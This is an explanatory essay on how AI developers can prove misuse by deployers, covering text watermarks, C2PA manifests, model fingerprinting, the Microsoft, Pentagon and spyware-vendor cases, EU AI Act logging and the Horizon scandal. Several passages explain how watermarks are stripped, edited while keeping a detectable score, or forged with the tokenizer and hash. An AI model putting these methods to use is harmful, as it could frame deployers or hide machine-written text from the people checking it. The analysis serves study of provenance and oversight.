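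Suppose a letter has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and 90 of the tokens are green. Unmarked text would average 50 green tokens with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, unmarked text would score that high about 3 times in 100 billion. An exact calculation gives about 7 in 10 billion, roughly twenty times more. Both figures are tiny, but the gap matters for weaker scores, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the z-score produces more false positives than its theory predicts.

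A score of 6.5 is strong evidence that the watermarked model chose many of the words, but it isn't evidence that anyone broke a rule, and 7 in 10 billion is not the probability that the lender is innocent. A refusal letter that a loan officer read and approved would score just as high as one that nobody read before it was sent.

Short texts seldom give a clear result. In the lender's case, the model returned "decline" and a sentence about unemployment. If that output had 20 tokens and 9 were green, the green share would again be 45 per cent, but the z-score would be only 2.1. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) required a z-score of 4.

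### Watermarks in commercial use

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. The watermark instead derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, without using a green list of favoured words. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are still random for the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards. The key has no effect where only one word is right, so code and factual statements carry less of the mark.

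Developers differ on whether deployers get marked text. The United Nations University notes that Anthropic's marking covers the API worldwide, but only for models launched since 2 August 2026, with older ones to follow. Customers can't switch it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI made marking optional for API customers in October. In the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a reply corrected an earlier answer and confirmed that it does. An unmarked letter from the lender could therefore mean only that the lender used an older model or never turned marking on.

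Editing weakens all of these marks. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) tested a research scheme called HammingMark, and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had a second model paraphrase watermarked text from two open models. The table lists their results alongside OpenAI's figures.

| Watermark | Text tested | Share detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 200 tokens, unedited | About 80% | 1% target |
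| OpenAI | A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 1% target |
| HammingMark | Unedited | 97–100% | 1% |
| HammingMark | Paraphrased or rewritten | 82–97% | 1% |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, OLMoE model | Paraphrased | 34.9% | At most 1.1% |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, DeepSeek model | Paraphrased | 57.0% | At most 1.1% |

HammingMark has one detector that works best on clean text and another for edited text. An examiner who doesn't know whether a letter was edited may run both, which could nearly double the false positives. Researchers have also proved that strong watermarking against unlimited rewriting is impossible.

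Suppose that, before any test, a court thinks a 200-token letter is as likely as not to have come from OpenAI's model. At the published rates, a detection would raise the probability to about 99 per cent. Even if someone had changed a quarter of the words, a detection would raise it to about 94 per cent, because false positives stay rare. A negative result would be much weaker evidence, lowering the probability to about 17 per cent for an unedited letter but only to 46 per cent for the edited one.

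Removing the mark on purpose is also easy. InfoQ (2026) reports that open-source removal tools appeared within hours of the rollout. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes one developer who says he released such a tool because he disliked Anthropic's approach, not to help anyone break the law. A deployer that uses one isn't necessarily hiding misuse.

Claude's mark doesn't identify the customer. In principle, a watermark could carry an account number. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested marks that encode 32 bits, enough to number about 4 billion accounts. When 10 per cent of the words were edited, the detectors almost never recovered the whole message. A wrong digit in an account number would point to the wrong customer, so this kind of mark isn't ready to identify a deployer.

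### The EU's marking duty

Developers now mark text mainly because of Article 50(2) of the AI Act. In Osborne Clarke's amended text, the article requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the deployer's input. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has now passed.

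The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and apply at least two kinds of mark to most other content. By 2 February 2027, their watermark detectors must work together, so that a person can check a suspicious file without trying each company's tool in turn.

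The code's first draft required internal logging where necessary, but the final version makes it optional. A signatory that marks every output can therefore comply without recording which customer received each one.

The code also leaves a gap in the deployer's records. Deployers must disclose that AI generated a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields points out that a deployer relying on this exception must name the responsible person and document its review process, but need not record each review. A deployer could therefore follow the code and still be unable to prove that anyone read a particular article.

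IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that signatories must add terms forbidding users to deliberately strip metadata from AI-generated content. This gives developers another rule to enforce, but missing metadata may only mean that someone re-saved the file.

Not everyone can use the detectors yet. Anthropic's help page says its text detector is available to selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude outputs, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says access begins with researchers, so the refused applicant probably couldn't test her own letter.

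### Signed files and response identifiers

For images and other files, developers have settled on C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that follows it attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest contains statements about how the file was made and a hash of its contents. The company whose software made the file digitally signs the manifest, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The signature covers only what the signer chose to state. Claude's manifests record that Claude made or processed the file but don't identify the user.

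OpenAI has added C2PA manifests to its images since 2024. It now also puts a SynthID watermark in the pixels, because manifests are easy to lose. Ampere.sh's *Claude AI Watermark Explained*, a vendor's guide, gives Anthropic's examples of how this happens, which are screenshots, format conversion and re-saving. Suppose a loan applicant forged a payslip with an image generator. The lender could read the manifest if she uploaded the original file, but not if she uploaded a photograph of her screen, and nothing in the photograph would show that the manifest had ever existed.

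Text that arrives through an API has no file to carry a manifest, but the developer's server returns a unique response identifier with each answer. Anyone could type an identifier at the foot of a letter, so it doesn't authenticate the text as a signature would. But if the deployer stores the identifier with the finished document and the developer still holds the matching entry, the two companies could tie a refusal letter to a specific request, even if the developer has already deleted the text.

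### Recognising an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A deployer that does this sends the developer no requests, and it can leave out the watermark because it controls the software that picks each token. The developer may then have to recognise its model inside somebody else's product.

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2, a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, without mentioning Kimi. *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, on besthub.dev, reports that a developer debugging Cursor's API found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" apparently stood for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. *What Cursor Didn't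 Say About Composer 2* quotes his conclusion that the model was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model". Cursor soon confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5 as a base, but said that only about a quarter of the computing had gone into that base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

The identifier was stronger evidence than the tokenizer match, since Cursor or a supplier had presumably chosen the name. Moonshot publishes its tokenizer, so a company could use it with a model trained from scratch. Together the two were strong evidence, and the confirmation removed the remaining doubt.

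Knowing where the model came from didn't settle whether Cursor had done anything wrong. Kimi K2.5's licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name prominently, and Du publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting it. Moonshot's company account later congratulated Cursor and described its access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership, which no test of the model could have revealed.

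A developer can also prepare evidence before release by training the model to answer a few secret phrases with specific nonsense responses. If a suspected product gives the same responses to several of those phrases, coincidence is very unlikely. Further training may erase the responses, though. The developer also needs a dated record of the phrases and responses, or the accused company could argue that the developer found odd responses in the product and later claimed to have planted them.

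Training a model on a watermarked model's answers can leave a trace of the watermark in the new model's output. In the 2025 experiment on datasets, text from a watermarked model scored about 20 on watermark detection, and a second model trained on that text produced output scoring about 6. Such evidence could help in disputes like Anthropic's with the Chinese laboratories, because it comes from the finished model and not from account data. But the experiment used green lists, which Claude's watermark doesn't. As watermarked text spreads across the web, a laboratory's model could also pick up a faint trace from it, even if the laboratory never opened an account.

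### From a mark to an account

Suppose the lender had emailed the applicant a full-page refusal, and a detector found Claude's watermark in it. The watermark would link the refusal to Claude, and the letterhead would link it to the lender. Anthropic could then search its content log for the wording and, if it found a match, identify the account, the key and the time. If Anthropic had already deleted the text, it might still have a record that Claude generated a response of the right length a few seconds before the lender sent the email. Without a response identifier, that record would be weak evidence for a lender that screens thousands of files a day.

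A matching entry gives the developer good proof of the source, the account and the time, but no proof that the use was forbidden. Even the model's role can remain unclear. Anthropic concedes that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. For example, a loan officer might have made the decision, drafted the letter and asked Claude to improve it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark can appear even on text the model only proofread. Anthropic replies that a few corrections may leave too little to detect.

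The match doesn't show who published the text either. If the lender ran a chatbot, a customer could copy an answer, cut the sentence that qualified it, and post the rest under the lender's name.

### Forged marks

Claude's watermark contains no customer's name, so nobody can frame a particular deployer with the mark alone. A forger would have to add something else that points to the deployer, such as a lender's letterhead. The forger could easily get the mark by writing an insulting refusal and asking Claude to translate it into Spanish. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result would carry a genuine watermark.

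Altering a real letter is just as simple. In the green-list example, replacing five tokens can affect at most ten of the counts, because each new token also changes the list for the next one. At worst, 80 of the 200 tokens would still be green, which gives a z of 4.9. Five tokens are enough to turn "unemployment" into "your recent pregnancy". The watermark's resistance to editing helps a developer trace a text, but it would also help this forger. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering* addresses this problem by pairing complementary watermarks to detect changes as well as the source.

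Someone who knows how a detector works can also write marked text without using the model. *WaterJudge* notes that scoring green-list text takes only the tokenizer and the hashing function, and a forger with both could choose green words. Keeping the detector on the developer's servers protects the key, but a forger with access to the detector could still submit drafts until one passed. C2PA is harder to abuse because any change to the file breaks the signature. But a forger can sign false statements with their own certificate, so an examiner has to check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid.

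A thief with the lender's API key could do the most damage, because the watermark and the log entry would both be genuine and the lender would have to rely on its own network records.

The developer's content log is the natural check against the cruder forgeries, as it would contain the original wording or no such letter at all. After 30 days, an empty search may mean only that the developer has deleted the entry, so the lender would have to rely on its own archive. If it could produce every letter it sent that week, each with its response identifier, it could show that the forged one was not among them. The applicant's lawyer could still suggest that the lender had removed the letter before handing over the archive.

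## Cases where the developer cannot see the use

Some developers never have a record of the content their models process, because the contract bars them from seeing it or because the model runs on someone else's machines. They have to support a claim of misuse with other records, and the deployer they want to accuse usually holds the most useful ones.

### Where the model runs

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can usually see | Who controls the content |
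|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's servers, with content off limits | Account, bills, volumes, emails with the customer | The customer |
| In another company's cloud | Whatever the cloud company passes on | The cloud company and the customer |
| On the customer's own or a classified network | The contract and the model versions delivered | The customer or its contractor |
| On any machine, from downloaded weights | Nothing after the download | Whoever runs the model |

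If the lender used Claude for loan screening through Amazon's cloud, Amazon would bill the lender and hold the account records, so Anthropic would probably have to start by asking Amazon who the customer was. If the lender ran a model on its own server, the supplier would know which version it had delivered and little else.

The last row covers open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. The developer can test finished products for traces of its model, but otherwise depends on outside reports. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. The evidence came from the researchers' own published paper, which is stronger proof of conduct than most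 API logs. A developer can't expect this kind of evidence from a deployer that wants to hide its use.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Israel's defence ministry stored data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and bought AI services from the company, including translation. Microsoft reviewed the ministry's use twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. Although the data was on its own servers, Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from opening customers' files for such reviews.

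The first review followed employee concerns and press reports about the war in Gaza. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

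A review that finds no breach is good evidence of compliance only if the reviewers would probably have found one had it occurred. Suppose the probability of a breach was 50 per cent before the review, and that interviews and business documents would reveal one breach in five. A clean result would lower that probability only to 44 per cent.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of 6 August that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. The unit had reportedly kept large volumes of calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a segregated part of Azure since 2022. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to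 the unit. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company began a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and again did not look at the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

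Storage records are useful evidence, but they don't show what was stored. At 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for audio files, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 200 million hours of sound. It would also hold about 5 million hours of drone video at 5 megabits a second. If the ministry also used transcription and translation heavily, recorded speech would be the more likely explanation. Microsoft has not published which AI services the ministry used or how much it used them.

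The Guardian's report probably explains why the two reviews had different results. It named a unit, a kind of data and a purpose, so the reviewers knew which bills and emails to look for. Much of that material probably already existed in May. Smith credited the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft, who had information that the company couldn't access without breaking its promises to the customer. A developer in the same position should take a detailed outside complaint seriously, because it may not recognize the evidence in its own records until somebody explains what to look for.

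Microsoft never announced that it had proved a breach. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), explains that the company gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but it doesn't mention any reply on that point. The report notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, which The Guardian's sources identified as Amazon's. If the move took place, Microsoft's decision also removed the evidence from its own servers.

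Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. According to The Decoder, critics mainly object that neither Microsoft nor Covington ever looked at the content, so nobody has established what the ministry stored or how it used the data. They are right that this is unproven, but cutting off the services required less proof than a lawsuit would have. Examining the files would also have meant outsiders listening to the intercepted calls of the people whose privacy was at stake.

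The final report also announced five measures:

- Stricter review before Microsoft signs contracts for national security work.
- A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries.
- Periodic reviews of its policies, and of how they apply when circumstances change.
- More guidance for employees on acceptable use.
- A new channel, open to anonymous reports, for concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology.

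None of these lets Microsoft see a customer's content. They mostly help it learn more from its own employees, which may be the most practical response. An engineer who sets up a segregated storage area for an intelligence unit knows something about its purpose that billing records don't show. But an employee with a foreign security clearance may not be free to tell headquarters. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use.

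### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Microsoft could study storage bills, but Anthropic had almost nothing to study when people began asking how the Pentagon used Claude. Contractors have built Claude into classified government systems since 2024, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The government terms allow some uses that the ordinary usage policy forbids, such as analysing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but still ban mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

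The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic can do to enforce those two bans. Once the company hands over a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it can't see the prompts, directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model, change it or shut it down. The order calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". The government version of Claude also contains a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score. These scores might point to misuse, but only the customer can see them.

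These facts became public because of a dispute over the terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excludes it from certain defence contracts. One official justification was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

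Anthropic replied in a 96-page filing to a federal appeals court in Washington in April. It argued that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is inside classified military networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told the court it has no visibility, no technical ability and no "kill switch" after deployment.

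Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not alter or shut off Claude, so its word alone would be modest evidence. But the Pentagon gradually dropped its claim that Anthropic could. On 17 March, an under secretary declared that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter or shut off the model. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By August, the California court could treat Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed, and it ruled mostly in the company's favour.

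On 25 September, the Washington court upheld a designation under a different statute, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

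If Anthropic wins on the question of access, it would be harder for the company to accuse the Pentagon of misuse later. Anthropic has said on the record that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would need a whistleblower, a leak or the Pentagon's own files as evidence.

The developer could also ask how its system is being used, but the dispute showed that asking carries a risk. The Pentagon's reasons for the designation included its claim that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The California judge rejected the Pentagon's reasoning and wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions". A supplier that depends on government contracts may still decide not to ask.

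#### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that ran Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets.

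In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He still maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude".

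The Next Web fairly objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know whether it followed the principle. Amodei may well have known that Maven's procedures required a person to approve each target, but a procedure shows only what people were supposed to do. Similarly, the lender's original instructions would show that a loan officer was supposed to read each refusal. Evidence of what happened in a particular strike or refusal has to come from records made at the time.

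The military says it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Critics fear that approval becomes a formality at that pace. But the average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared targets weeks earlier. Approval records from Maven, if the system keeps them, might show who accepted the target, when, and which intelligence they opened before doing so.

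The Pentagon controls any records that could prove misuse. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, Claude might have ranked a target from bad data or played no part. Anthropic has no records of its own that could show which happened.

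### Logs that the deployer must keep

The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to keep the kind of record that Microsoft and Anthropic lacked. The duty covers high-risk systems, and three articles divide the work:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
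- **Article 26(6)** requires the deployer to do the same with the logs under its own control.

The deployer's duty to keep logs matters most in the lender's case, because the developer of the underlying model would probably control none of the logs if the loan-screening software ran on the lender's servers. The duty differs somewhat for financial institutions, which keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

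High-risk systems under the AI Act are mainly those put to sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, migration control and assessing creditworthiness, and those in products that already need safety approval, such as toys and lifts. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products to 2 August 2028. A lender that used AI to refuse someone credit in September 2026 therefore had no duty under the Act to log the decision.

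Article 2 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, excludes systems in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not have required the Israeli defence ministry or the Pentagon to keep a log of such uses.

Since 2 August 2026, a person in the EU who is refused credit on the basis of a high-risk system's output has generally been able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because of the delay, as Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the deployer will owe that explanation for about sixteen months without any duty under the Act to have kept the records behind it.

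#### What a compliant log can leave out

Once the duties apply, the Act will set minimum log content for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A credit-scoring log doesn't have to name the person who checked the result, so a lender could follow Article 12 and still have no record of whether a loan officer opened the applicant's file.

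Logs for credit scoring must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Mahale argues that a provider can meet those purposes by recording the system as a whole, without recording which part produced a particular answer. Technical standards could fill in the details, but the European Commission's request for a logging standard asks only for specifications that cover the elements of Article 12. European standards bodies took comments on a draft until 20 August 2026, and it may be more specific.

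The six-month period is also much shorter than the ten years for which providers must keep technical documentation. An investigator in 2030 might find complete documentation of how the lender's system was meant to work but no record of what it did on a given day.

#### Why a complete log may not identify the cause

Suppose the lender replaced its single request with an AI agent that looks up the applicant's employment record, summarises her file, and calls a tool that writes "decline" into the lender's database. The log lists each step in the right order. The lookup returned the wrong employment status, and the tool call acted on it, so an investigator could reasonably blame either step.

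Mahale tested this problem on an artificial four-step chain. A lookup and a final tool call each counted for half of the outcome, the tool call usually copied the lookup, and the other two steps had no effect. An existing method that looks for the last step that could still have changed the result selected the tool call in all 60 runs. Mahale's method, which changes one step and replays the rest with the same random draws, selected the lookup in 52.

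Both methods are defensible, because one finds the point where the outcome became settled and the other finds the step that made the difference. A developer and a deployer could take the same log to court and name different causes. In about one run in ten, Mahale's method found that the lookup had no effect when it had contributed. He also hasn't tried the method on a working system, so his figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

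His method needs a record of the random draws, which the Act does not require. Sending the applicant's file to the same model again is a poor substitute. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. If the lender's model returned "approve" on a second try, that would not prove that it had returned "approve" in September.

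Even if both sides agreed on the step, the lender's record of the software change would still have to show who let the tool write refusals without review.

The deployer may also lack information that only the developer has. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on recruitment systems that use another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that the company building such a system may struggle to get the technical information it needs to prove that it complies with the Act. The lender could have perfect records of its loan officers' work and still be unable to explain why the model confused maternity leave with unemployment, so both companies' files would be needed.

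### Spyware vendors and their customers' logs

Companies that sell spyware to governments have dealt with a similar problem for years. Their customers run the software on their own premises against secret targets, and the vendor hears about abuse when a journalist or activist finds the spyware on a phone.

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, has long said that it doesn't operate the systems it sells and can't see whom its customers target. After an international group of newspapers published allegations of widespread abuse in July 2021, NSO added that customers must give it this information when it investigates. The contract therefore lets NSO see the logs, but only once it has a reason to ask and if the customer complies.

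This right has sometimes led NSO to end a customer's contract. In August 2020 NSO learned that a customer might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and one of her lawyers in London. It alerted the lawyer through an adviser, investigated, and later told the English High Court that it had ended the contract. The court found in 2021 that agents of Dubai or the United Arab Emirates had hacked the phones with the ruler's express or implied authority. NSO documents that an American court unsealed in 2024 referred to ten customers the company had cut off for abuse.

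The right is much less convincing when NSO uses it to clear itself. NSO has said its own inquiry found no link between its technology and the 2018 murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Amnesty International's forensic laboratory later reported traces of Pegasus on his fiancée's phone, dating from days after his death. Both findings can be true, since they concern different phones, but outsiders cannot examine the logs behind NSO's finding.

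WhatsApp also challenged NSO's account of its own role when it sued the company in California over attacks on about 1,400 users. According to WhatsApp's filings, NSO's customers only had to enter a target's phone number, and the company's system did the rest. The judge found NSO liable in December 2024. When a supplier blames its customers entirely, a court is likely to examine what the supplier's own software did automatically.

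#### Paragon and Italy

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli-founded vendor, broke with its Italian customers over a request to check one phone. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp disclosed that it had warned roughly 90 people that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had targeted them. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, which had investigated the youth wing of the prime minister's party. Within a week, The Guardian reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy. The government first denied this, then announced that the two sides had suspended use of the software.

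Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's secret services, reported in June that the services had used Graphite lawfully against several activists who helped migrants at sea. It had also searched the software's databases and logs at the two intelligence agencies and found no sign that either had targeted Cancellato. It described the end of the contracts as a decision by both sides.

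A few days later, Paragon gave a different account to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. It said it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against the journalist in breach of Italian law and its terms. The authorities declined, and Paragon said it had ended the contracts for that reason. The Italian security services confirmed that they had rejected the offer. They considered the check invasive and impossible to verify, and argued that opening such records to a foreign private company would have damaged their standing with allied services.

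Paragon couldn't enforce its terms without some answer about Cancellato's phone, and a customer that investigates itself has an interest in the result. But an intelligence service would take a risk by letting a foreign supplier search its targets, even if the service had done nothing wrong. The committee's search was a workable compromise because the committee was independent of the agencies that used the spyware, though it belonged to the same state.

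The committee's search was also limited to certain agencies. On 12 June, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence of Graphite on the phones of two other journalists, including a colleague of Cancellato's at Fanpage. It linked both attacks to the same Paragon customer, which it didn't name. If that customer was an agency outside the committee's search, or a foreign government, the Italian logs could be accurate and still not show the attack.

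### When the deployer refuses

A deployer's refusal to share records is some evidence of misuse, but its strength depends on how often an honest deployer would also refuse. Suppose the probability of misuse is 50 per cent before the request, and 90 per cent of deployers that misused the system would refuse. Perhaps 80 per cent of honest intelligence services would also refuse, to protect their secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability of misuse only from 50 to 53 per cent. A lender has fewer good reasons to withhold one applicant's file from a supplier that already processed it. If only 10 per cent of honest lenders would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent.

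An honest lender is less likely to refuse if the developer asks for less. The developer could ask for a single entry, rather than the whole archive, showing whether anyone opened the file for one application between the model's answer and the rejection email. An outside accountant could look up the entry and report only yes or no, with the time and the employee's role. This would also meet much of Italy's objection to Paragon, because the supplier would never search the customer's system.

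If the lender still refuses, the developer may be able to sue on the duty to cooperate in its contract, or ask a court to order disclosure in the applicant's case. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities. But a developer that wants a general right to inspect a deployer's logs has to negotiate it, because the Act doesn't give providers one.

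A developer's power to cut off a deployer depends on where the model runs. Microsoft could disable subscriptions on its own servers within hours. Anthropic could only have declined to supply the next version of Claude, and the version already on the Pentagon's networks would have kept working. A company that has published its model's weights can withdraw a deployer's licence, but the deployer's copy will still run.

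Cutting off a customer can also make the facts harder to establish. Once the contract ends, the customer may no longer have a duty to answer questions and has less reason to preserve its files. The contract should therefore keep the duties to cooperate and to preserve logs in force for a fixed period after termination. Before cutting off any service, the developer should also request the specific log entry, set a deadline, and instruct the customer to preserve the entry.

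## Making a log credible to an outsider

Even if the lender handed over the entry for the refused applicant, her lawyer could fairly challenge it because the lender's own software wrote it. The developer has the same problem with its log. Its software wrote the entries, its servers stored them, and one of its engineers would have to explain to the court what the fields mean. Each company stands to gain if the court believes its log.

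### The Horizon prosecutions

For more than a decade, Britain's Post Office relied on its own computer records against the self-employed sub-postmasters who run most of its branches. From 1999 it equipped them with Horizon, an accounting system from ICL Pathway, later part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It often prosecuted as well, which it could do without state prosecutors.

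The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. According to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the Post Office itself prosecuted 736 people. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, about 8 a year compared with 53 a year afterwards.

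Many of the shortfalls were errors in the software. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had repeatedly denied that anyone could make such remote changes. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes his finding that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) adds that some people were wrongly imprisoned.

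Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024. No one at the Post Office had been criminally charged over them when Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the police were waiting for the inquiry's final report, expected no earlier than September 2026.

A sub-postmaster who suspected a bug in Horizon needed Fujitsu's error records to prove it. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended, though it did not prosecute anyone. An AI developer that accuses a deployer based on its own logs is both the software's supplier and the accuser.

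Horizon handled most transactions correctly, and the Post Office defended it as robust. But because theft is rare, even a tiny error rate could make many of the theft accusations false, as with automated flags.

### The presumption that the computer works

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England to show that a computer was operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Bentham's Gaze article *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* explains that this requirement became burdensome as the volume of computer evidence grew.

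The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had told the Commission that prosecutions might fail on technical requirements alone. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts returned to the common law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, from a professional body for expert witnesses, explains that if the defence can show the software may have malfunctioned, the burden passes back to the party relying on it. A sub-postmaster without access to Fujitsu's files could seldom show this.

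Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters, though. The House of Lords held in 1993 that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could vouch for them, and the Post Office had witnesses who would vouch for Horizon.

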